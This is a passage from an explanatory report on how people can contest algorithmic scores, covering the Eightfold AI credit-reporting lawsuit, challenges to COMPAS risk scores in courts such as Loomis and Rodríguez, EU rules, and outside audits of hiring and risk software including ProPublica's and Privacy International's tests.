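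In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law on credit and background checks. Their claim does not require proof of discrimination. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media and scores applicants from 0 to 5. If such a score is a *consumer report*, applicants have rights to notice and to dispute errors. They also allege that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates "before a human being ever looks at their application", according to the complaint as quoted in *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a blog post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

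Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not cover software that analyses applicants' own submissions for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply, the company denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Mills still treated the question as open in October.

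The case depends heavily on where Eightfold got its data. If it added outside data to the CV that an applicant sent to the employer, it looks more like a background-check company, and applicants have more need to correct what it found. It looks more like a tool for reading applications if it scored only the CV. The plaintiffs also lost some official support in May 2025, when the federal consumer bureau withdrew its 2024 guidance applying the act to such scores.

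If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a score must first give them a copy of it. The supplier generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and people can claim $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations without proving a loss.

Applicants who request their file might still not get everything, because the act lets reporting companies withhold "risk scores or predictors". Eightfold could argue that it has to disclose only the underlying data. The copy from the employer would then matter more, because it should contain whatever report the employer used. The applicant would also receive it before the rejection became final, when the employer could still offer an interview after learning of the missing three years.

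## Contesting a risk score in a criminal case

Bail hearings in busy American courts often last only a few minutes, so a defendant may have only that long to contest a risk score, whereas a rejected job applicant has weeks to work out what went wrong. The defence lawyer may have met the client that morning, and must also use the hearing to address the charge, the client's job and family, and where the client will live.

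A lawyer can challenge the input data, the formula, the tool's validity for people like the client, or how the judge uses the score.

| Target | Example | What the lawyer needs | Possible at a first bail hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | The file lists a missed court date that never happened | The answers behind the score and the court record | Yes, if both arrive in time |
| Weights and formula | An old missed date counts as much as a recent one | The scoring method | Only if it is public |
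| Validity | Nobody has tested the tool on women | A study of how well it predicts for women | Only if someone has already done one |
| Use | The judge reads a 7 as a 70% chance of missing court | The share of people with a 7 who missed court | Yes, if the figure is public |

### Wrong input data

Suppose a tool adds one point for one missed court date and two points for two or more. A defendant's file shows two missed dates, but the court had postponed one of those hearings. If the point values are public, the defense lawyer can show in under a minute that a score of 7 should be 6. This correction could decide whether the defendant is released if local guidelines recommend release at 6 and detention at 7, but a correction from 9 to 8 might change nothing.

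American courts are fairly receptive to this kind of challenge, at least at sentencing, where defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge had violated that right by refusing to show a defendant the full risk assessment rather than just a summary.

An answer that records somebody's opinion is harder to correct. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, describes one such case in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him over an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. About 26 years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, trained service dogs for veterans, and had a job and a home waiting. The parole board refused to release him in July 2016, and one of its main concerns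 was his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, the commercial tool that New York used.

New York's version of COMPAS assessed prison behaviour using the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes".

### Secret weights

Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong, but he could not tell whether it had affected his score. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

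He got round this by comparing reports with other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

This was good evidence that question 19 strongly affected the score, but the 8 and the 1 were another man's scores, and nobody recalculated Rodríguez's. In September 2016 a staff member agreed in writing that his answer should change. No new assessment followed, even after he filed a formal grievance. He returned to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

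The prison could have settled the matter by changing one answer and running the software again. A rerun takes minutes and doesn't disclose the formula, so it would suit a bail hearing too. Correcting one answer for one person reveals very little about the formula's weights, though a company could object that many reruns together would reveal them. A right to a rerun seems the easiest improvement to make for people scored by tools with secret formulas. It would not help someone whose answers are all correct and who believes the formula is wrong.

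### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis brought the best-known challenge to a secret risk-score formula, and lost. He was charged over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

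Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected each of his three claims in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis said he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct those answers, or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

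Loomis argued that a sentence should fit the individual and objected to COMPAS because it describes groups. The court agreed that a sentence based mainly on the score would raise a constitutional problem. It found no such problem when the score was one factor among several and the judge remained free to disregard it.

Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that considering sex made the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

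The court's response on accuracy is the weakest. Checking the 21 answers shows whether the inputs are right, but not whether the formula gives 12 arrests a sensible weight. The response on gender has a similar gap. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, yet the court concluded that using it improved accuracy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

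### Warnings that a judge cannot apply

The Wisconsin court did not give judges a free hand. Every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
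- the developer designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust a score, but no way to work out how far to discount it. If a Black defendant scores 8, a judge who has read the warning about minority offenders still can't tell whether to treat the score as an 8, a 7 or a 5. The court cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. The court noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis. It said it was in no position to judge the science, which left that question to trial judges.

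The warnings are also the same in every file, so judges probably stop noticing them. They are more useful to defence lawyers, who can cite the report instead of calling an expert to show that nobody has validated the tool locally.

### Trade secrets against the right to a defence

Developers argue that if they have to reveal their methods, competitors will copy them and nobody will invest in better tools. Some judges also worry that forcing disclosure could mean losing the evidence. In a Pennsylvania murder case, the defence wanted to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples. According to the Washington Monthly article, the judge refused partly because the developer might then decline to testify, which would seriously damage the prosecution's case. The defendant, Michael Robinson, faced the death penalty at trial without access to the code, and the jury acquitted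 him.

The defence responds that people should be able to test the evidence against them. At trial, the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A lawyer can't cross-examine software, so examining the code is the nearest substitute. But this argument doesn't much help the defendant who scored 7, because courts generally don't apply the right to confront witnesses at bail or sentencing hearings, where most risk scores appear. Loomis therefore had to rely on the vaguer right to due process.

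Judges usually compromise by issuing a *protective order*, which lets named people examine the secret material but makes them punishable if they pass it on. Business rivals already exchange secrets under such orders in civil lawsuits. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should go no further than this to protect a company, and that trade secrets should not be privileged in criminal cases. Members of Congress have twice proposed this in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act (Wexler, 2025), but neither bill became law.

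There is some evidence that giving defendants access to source code does not ruin companies. TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix, offers defendants its code under a protective order, and in 2017 it claimed 54% of the US market. Secrecy can hide faults. After a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code for its own DNA program, defence experts found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave a defendant access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order.

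Wexler accepts that protective orders can fail and secrets may leak. Wexler's position is still stronger, since a company can sue over a leak but a prisoner cannot get back years spent in prison because of a faulty score.

Governments also claim secrecy, as the British government did when it refused to release the OASys manual. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, a 2025 article by Wexler on police secrecy in the US, proposes that courts consider how carefully an agency guarded the information before the dispute began. Under that test, an agency that had emailed a manual to hundreds of staff without restrictions would struggle to claim it was secret when a defendant asked for it.

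### A protective order for COMPAS

In New York, people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued the parole board in 2018. They argued that the board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. By 26, he had received a high score for violence and been refused parole three times.

In February 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to produce the statistical models behind two of its scales and the data on past offenders it had used to build them. Only the lawyers and an approved expert could see them. The prisoners chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had said publicly that Northpointe should go out of business. The company objected that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The court rejected the objection in *Flores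 v. Stanford* (2021) because Rudin's review was vital to the case and she had never worked for a competitor.

The order shows that a court can let an opposing expert examine COMPAS without making it public. But the prisoners themselves could not see the material, although a prisoner may be the person most likely to notice an error, as Rodríguez did. The lawyers could use it only in that lawsuit and had to return or destroy it afterwards, so the next defendant would have to start again. The order also came three years after the lawsuit began, which would be too late for a bail hearing that is over the same day. An order that let a public defender's office examine a tool once and use the findings for all its clients would be far more useful.

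### Whether the tool works for people like the defendant

A tool can use correct data and a sensible formula and still predict badly for one group. In Canada, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained that the prison service was using five assessment tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole and temporary absences.

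Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that test results count as "information" and that the service had broken the law. The service had known for years about concerns about the accuracy of its assessment tools, but kept using them without doing the research to resolve those concerns. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools had overestimated his own risk.

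The Wisconsin and Canadian courts both dealt with risk tools that nobody had validated for the people being scored. Wisconsin's court told judges to be careful, while Canada's told the authority to find out whether the tools worked. The Canadian approach is better because neither a prisoner nor a judge can carry out a validation study. But the ruling gives an American defendant little to cite, because it rests on a Canadian statute and Ewert's constitutional claims failed.

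Ewert's challenge took 18 years. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the prison service closed his complaint in 2005 and promised to review its tools. The courts relied on that promise to dismiss his case in 2007, but the service never completed the promised research. When Ewert finally won, the court declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the tools or order a new assessment.

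Even good data might not settle the question for the defendant with a 7. Suppose 30% of all defendants who score 7 miss court, but only six of the 40 women with that score (15%) did so. By the Wilson formula used earlier for seeded-error tests, the true rate for women could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. The lawyer could argue that a 7 overstates the risk for women, but could not say by how much. The figures would also cover only women whom judges had released, and most lawyers will have no such figures.

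### How the official used the score

An accurate score can still be the wrong basis for a decision. Rodríguez's parole board was supposed to judge how he would behave after release, but it cited his risk of *prison misconduct*. That is an odd reason to keep him in prison, because the risk would end with his release. The score may still be some evidence of how he would behave elsewhere.

Wisconsin's court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge may use it to help decide whether the person can safely be supervised in the community, but not as the deciding factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

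These limits are hard to enforce because they overlap. A judge who decides that someone cannot safely be supervised in the community has in effect decided on prison, and Loomis's judge cited the score for that purpose. Almost every case file also contains other grounds that could support the sentence, such as a serious charge or a long record. Loomis's lawyer accepted that the sentence would have been lawful if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

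At a bail hearing, explaining the score is often more useful than attacking it. If 30% of people with a score of 7 miss court, the defense lawyer can point out that 70% appear. The lawyer can also offer a fact the tool didn't count, such as a hospital record for the day of a missed hearing. Neither argument requires knowing the tool's formula, but both depend on a judge willing to depart from the score.

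Successfully challenging a risk score may not change the decision. Northpointe pointed out that seven of the eight named prisoners in the New York lawsuit had favourable COMPAS scores when the board refused them parole.

### The proposed federal evidence rule

US federal courts have considered a new rule for evidence produced by AI. At present, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. It is less clear whether this requirement applies when a party presents software output without an expert, for example through an employee who only ran the program.

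The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability test to the output itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance. The judge would consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain the output, the judge should usually exclude it, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

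The committee received more than 70 written comments and decided on 7 May 2026 not to move the rule forward. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and others said prosecutors were already using machine-generated evidence without experts. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad, so the redraft refers to "artificial intelligence". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

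Even if the draft rule is adopted, it will do almost nothing for people with risk scores, because it covers evidence presented at trial and the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings. Wisconsin's evidence rules have the same limit. When Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence, the court refused to consider the point because those rules don't apply at sentencing. A lawyer at a bail hearing could still use the draft's questions to ask the prosecutor who has tested the tool and on whom.

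### The European rules

In the EU, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers automated decisions by police, prisons and criminal courts. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The only safeguard the article names is the right to human intervention. The rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision appear only in the directive's preamble, whereas the GDPR includes the right to contest a decision in its corresponding article.

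Article 11's restriction on solely automated decisions would rarely help the defendant with a 7, because a judge decides on bail. The lawyer could borrow the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores and argue that the score was itself the decision because the judge drew strongly on it. But it would be difficult to prove that a judge who heard both sides had done so. The article also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. This ban looks more promising because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. Someone in Ewert's position could rely on it, but would need evidence about the whole group.

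Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has also banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police could not, for example, use AI to label someone a likely burglar because of their address, debts and answers to a personality test. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

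The bail tool would probably escape the ban. Its provider would say that it relies on the charge and past convictions, which are verifiable facts. The Act also lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk systems, so lawmakers expected some of them to remain legal. A defence lawyer could reply that adding up a person's past is still profiling, and that a ten-year-old conviction has no direct link to the present accusation. But the ban covers predictions of crime, and missing a court date is not a crime everywhere. Tools that simply add up points also may not count as AI under the Act.

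The most useful European ruling for a defendant is the EU Court of Justice's decision of 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19, which examined the rules under which authorities automatically screen air passenger data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court insisted that a person individually review every match by non-automated means before the authorities act on it. It had good reason to, since reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches.

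The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human review. It reasoned that they are so opaque that nobody may be able to say why a program flagged a particular person, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at stake.

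This judgment is close to the opposite of the Wisconsin ruling, in which seeing the answers and the final score was enough. It interprets a directive on passenger data, so applying it to bail is an inference. Its ban on self-learning systems would not cover a tool with a fixed formula, but its reasoning about remedies fits a secret bail score well. A result is just as hard to challenge when a company refuses to disclose the formula as when nobody understands it, and the company could disclose the formula at any time.

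### How often lawyers challenge scores

Nobody seems to have published counts of how often defence lawyers challenge risk scores or how often they succeed. Appeal rulings are a poor substitute, because most challenges never reach an appeal court. Most American defendants plead guilty, as Loomis did, and many of them never dispute their scores. Because Rodríguez was released, nobody had to rule on question 19. When a judge quietly disregards a score after hearing the defence, there is also no ruling to count.

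Lawyers who do not object at the hearing may also lose the chance to object later. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to decide whether using a risk assessment at sentencing violated due process, because the defence had not raised the issue before the sentencing judge. A lawyer with five minutes and no access to the formula can at least object for the record and ask for the answers used to calculate the score. If the lawyer later finds that the tool counted a postponed hearing as a missed one, the defendant can ask for a new bail decision, but may have spent days or weeks in jail by then.

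## Monitoring a system across many decisions from outside

An applicant or defendant who finds an error in their own file still can't tell whether the system treats women, older people or Black people worse than others. Finding out requires results for many people, which usually only the provider and the deployer have.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose software shortlists 20% of male applicants and 14% of equally qualified female applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.14 / 0.20, or 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, so this gap would normally justify a closer look.

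The software rejects 86 of every 100 women and would have rejected 80 at the men's rate. The gap accounts for six of the 86 rejections, but nobody can tell which six. A woman whom the software rejects doesn't see any of these figures.

A few dozen cases can mislead as well. If software gave 50 men and 50 women the same 17% chance of selection, the ratio would still fall below 0.80 in one direction or the other about 60% of the time, purely by luck. Investigators therefore also check whether chance could explain a gap. The number of applicants they need in each group is roughly:

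n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a fair system would trigger a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so investigators would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. They would need about 610 applicants per group for rates of 20% and 14%, and about 2,600 for rates of 20% and 17%, while a rejected applicant has only their own case.

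The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. It comes from guidelines that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) rejected in June. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, though the disparate impact doctrine remains. Investigators can still use the ratio as a statistic, and New York City's bias audits must report it.

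### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published bias audit | An employer or provider that gives an auditor its results | The organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Matched test applications | Invented applicants who differ in one trait | Nobody can invent a defendant or a prisoner |
| Pooled access requests | Hundreds of people who request their data and share them | The volunteers may not be typical |
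| Public records | A law that opens both scores and outcomes | Private employers' files are rarely public |
| Court discovery | A lawsuit that survives the first attempts to dismiss it | It takes years, and the findings may stay secret |
| Regulator's inspection | An authority with legal powers, staff and a reason to look | Affected people can't decide what it inspects |

Pooled access requests rarely produce enough data. If 3% of applicants took part, a sample of 610 men and 610 women would require an employer with more than 40,000 applicants. If only rejected people joined, they could compare their scores but could not calculate a selection rate. Pooling works better for complaints than for statistics. The 171 drivers who complained about Uber were enough to start a case because each knew what had happened to their own account.

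Discovery and inspections can cover the whole applicant pool, but they reveal a gap between groups only if the records include details such as age, which Workday says the plaintiffs' data lack. Inspections can also miss problems when employers are free to decline, as they were in the ICO's recruitment inquiry, because those with something to hide have little reason to volunteer.

### What a bias audit contains

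New York City's Local Law 144 is the main source of published audits, though few employers appear to have posted one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity, then divide each rate by the highest rate to get an *impact ratio*. For tools that give scores, the auditor can compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

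The calculations also cover combinations of race and sex, such as Black women (Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*), but auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must report how many people they could not assign to any group (Morgan Lewis, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law*, 2023).

The law sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.60 and keeping the tool. It also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so even a flawless audit may not show older applicants how the software treats people their age.

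An audit can also hide a gap by combining too many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics software to assess how applicants play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The researchers then tested each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a stricter statistical threshold than usual. With the usual threshold, the share of positions would have been 17.6%.

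Racial gaps in recommendations for different jobs can cancel out when the figures are combined. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. If software recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for one job and does the reverse for the other, the combined figures show no gap. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately, and point out that New York's guidance does not address the difference between separate and combined audits.

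Large employers have enough applicants to detect gaps, but an employer with 200 applicants for a job could detect only a huge one. To detect smaller gaps, it would have to combine data from similar jobs or several years of recruitment, which could hide differences between those jobs or years.

### Privacy International's tests

Outsiders can test hiring software without an employer's cooperation if they can open an account. In January and February 2026, Privacy International signed up for free trials of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results that July. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) sets out the method.

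The researchers posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using the charity's past job descriptions. Two staff members each wrote a basic CV and applied to all ten advertisements for one of the jobs. They then applied ten times to a single advertisement, and repeated the first test with CVs written by ChatGPT. On Talenteria, they also completed 16 video interviews with an AI interviewer, giving the same scripted answers each time.

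| Identical material | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria: legal officer's own CV | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria: technologist's own CV | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria: legal officer's video interview | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
| Manatal: technologist's ChatGPT CV | 55% | 78% |

An employer that rejected everyone who scored below 6 would have turned down two of the ten identical legal officer applications. When the researchers set that threshold on Talenteria and submitted applications again, the software enforced it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

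Both platforms gave the ChatGPT CVs higher scores, although one of these CVs still contained a placeholder where the degree should have been. The scores do not clearly show a preference for AI writing, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the job advertisement, while the staff members' CVs were bare lists of education and work. The difference may come from matching the advertisement's wording, which is the explanation Talenteria (2026) gave in its reply.

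Talenteria also accepted that scores can vary, but argued that human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently too. That is plausible, but Privacy International did not run the same test on recruiters, so its results don't show which varies more. Talenteria said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the score. Manatal did not reply.

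The tests covered two CVs, two jobs and trial versions of two products, so the variation may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But two different scores for one CV are enough to prove that a system is inconsistent.

Privacy International found inconsistent scores but did not compare groups, so its results do not show discrimination. It could test for discrimination by sending pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, though the random variation in scores would make a difference harder to detect. The range of 1.73 points across ten runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. Detecting an average difference of 0.2 points between two names would then take roughly 120 applications per name.

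Economists have run much larger matched tests. In a study that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. A test like this detects unequal treatment by the whole hiring process, but can't show whether software or a recruiter caused it. It is also hard to use with game-based assessments like those of pymetrics, because a tester would have to play equally well under every name.

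### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Public records made possible the best-known outside analysis of a risk score. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, a state with strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the work:

1. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial.
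2. Reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth.
3. They added jail and prison records, to account for time when a person was not free to reoffend.
4. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and compared the results by race as the sheriff had recorded it.

The analysis depended on all of these records. Without names and birth dates, for example, nobody could have linked a score to a later arrest. A check of 400 cases found matching errors in 3.75% of them.

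Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high reoffended.

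Both claims can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. The table shows a hypothetical tool that rates 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 500 |
| Rated high risk who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 500 |
| Rated low risk who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
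| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The developer can say that the tool is *calibrated*, because in both groups 60% of people rated high and 20% of people rated low reoffend. A critic can say that people who don't reoffend are nearly twice as likely to be rated high in group A as in group B. Both are describing the same 2,000 people. The developer measures what share of people with each rating reoffend, while the critic measures what share of non-reoffenders were rated high.

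Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects the figures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. For group A, this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot also match on both FPR and FNR, unless everyone rated high risk reoffends. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

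The gap in errors is therefore not enough to prove that the formula is biased, but a calibrated tool can still be unfair to use. If a high rating leads to jail, harmless people in group A lose their freedom more often, even though the rating is calibrated. The same gap does little damage if a high rating leads only to a reminder about the court date. Chouldechova rightly treats fairness as a social and ethical question that statistics alone can't settle.

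The data also record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the tool could predict arrests equally well for both races and still exaggerate how much crime Black defendants commit. ProPublica also could not find out what caused the gap, because the formula was secret. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, none of the 137 questions asked about race, but some, such as whether a parent had ever been to prison, may be related to it.

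Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly included 998 reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, while leaving out non-reoffenders followed for equally short periods. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, but hardly changed the disputed error rates. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, which few employers or software companies do.

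### Who can act for affected people

An organisation that deals with many cases can notice a pattern more easily than an individual applicant or defendant. For job applicants, this organisation might be a trade union or works council. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell workers' representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. German works councils have a stronger power, because an employer needs the council's consent to its guidelines for selecting staff, even when AI draws them up. A council could consent on the condition that it receives selection rates every year. But councils represent current employees, and may not spend much effort on rejected applicants.

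Under the GDPR, anyone can authorise a nonprofit group to bring a *representative complaint* on their behalf. EU countries may also let groups act without a particular person's authorisation. This is more useful in recruitment, because applicants often don't know that software rejected them. The group still needs evidence, and it can get this through a complaint only if the regulator investigates.

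Equality bodies are public institutions that work against discrimination. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, Belgium's equality body took a company to court after a director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The EU Court of Justice held that the statement could be discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. When software discriminates, there is no such statement to act on, so equality bodies need to be able to investigate. EU countries had until June 2026 to implement two directives that strengthen these bodies' powers and resources.

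Article 77 of the AI Act also lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, obtain the documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether the system violated someone's rights, the authorities can ask for technical tests. In Europe, this could be the most useful way to monitor a system from outside, but the duties to produce most of that documentation don't start until December 2027.

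In criminal cases, a public defender's office may be best placed to monitor a system from outside. It could record every client's score, race and outcome, and with a few thousand clients it could test for racial gaps that no single lawyer would see. It still wouldn't know how jailed clients would have behaved if released.

### Moving oversight to institutions

All these groups act after a system is in use, and most need permission to see the data. Green, who doubts that individual reviewers can catch a system's errors, would have institutions decide whether an agency may use the system. A full version of this proposal would let a public body approve a system before use, audit it regularly and withdraw it if it failed.

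OxRec is a good argument for outside monitoring, since a check of its code before launch would have found the swapped formulas that Dutch probation staff missed for years. But an institution monitoring many decisions would not notice that one defendant's file contains another person's conviction, so somebody still has to read the file.

The first difficulty is getting access to data. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company agreed, and their access ended in December 2025. The agreement barred the company from editing or vetoing the research. A public body could demand data that researchers must negotiate for, but it would also need to know what to measure. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about the right fairness measure among auditors' common obstacles, along with restricted data and disagreement over who counts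 as a legitimate auditor. The COMPAS dispute suggests choosing the measure before anyone sees the results, because a developer could otherwise report whichever measure its tool passes.

How much work monitoring takes depends partly on how often systems change. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. An employer that gets 610 applications from each group in a year would have just enough data for one test, but those applications might have gone through 12 versions of the software. A public body could avoid this by keeping a bank of test applications and running them through every new version. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 different models. For software as inconsistent as Talenteria's trial version, each application would need several runs.

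Auditors also need to be independent. New York bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the companies involved, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who reports unfavorable results may not be hired again. A public body could instead assign auditors and collect the fees.

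Even criticism of the audit rules can come from people with a commercial interest. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the data New York requires and the groups its rules cover. They have examined real audits but also work for a company that developed software to help employers comply.

Finally, nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Only about 40% of the pymetrics applicants gave their race. At that response rate, detecting the gap between 20% and 14% would take about 1,500 applicants per group instead of 610, and the result could still be wrong if people who withheld their race fared differently.

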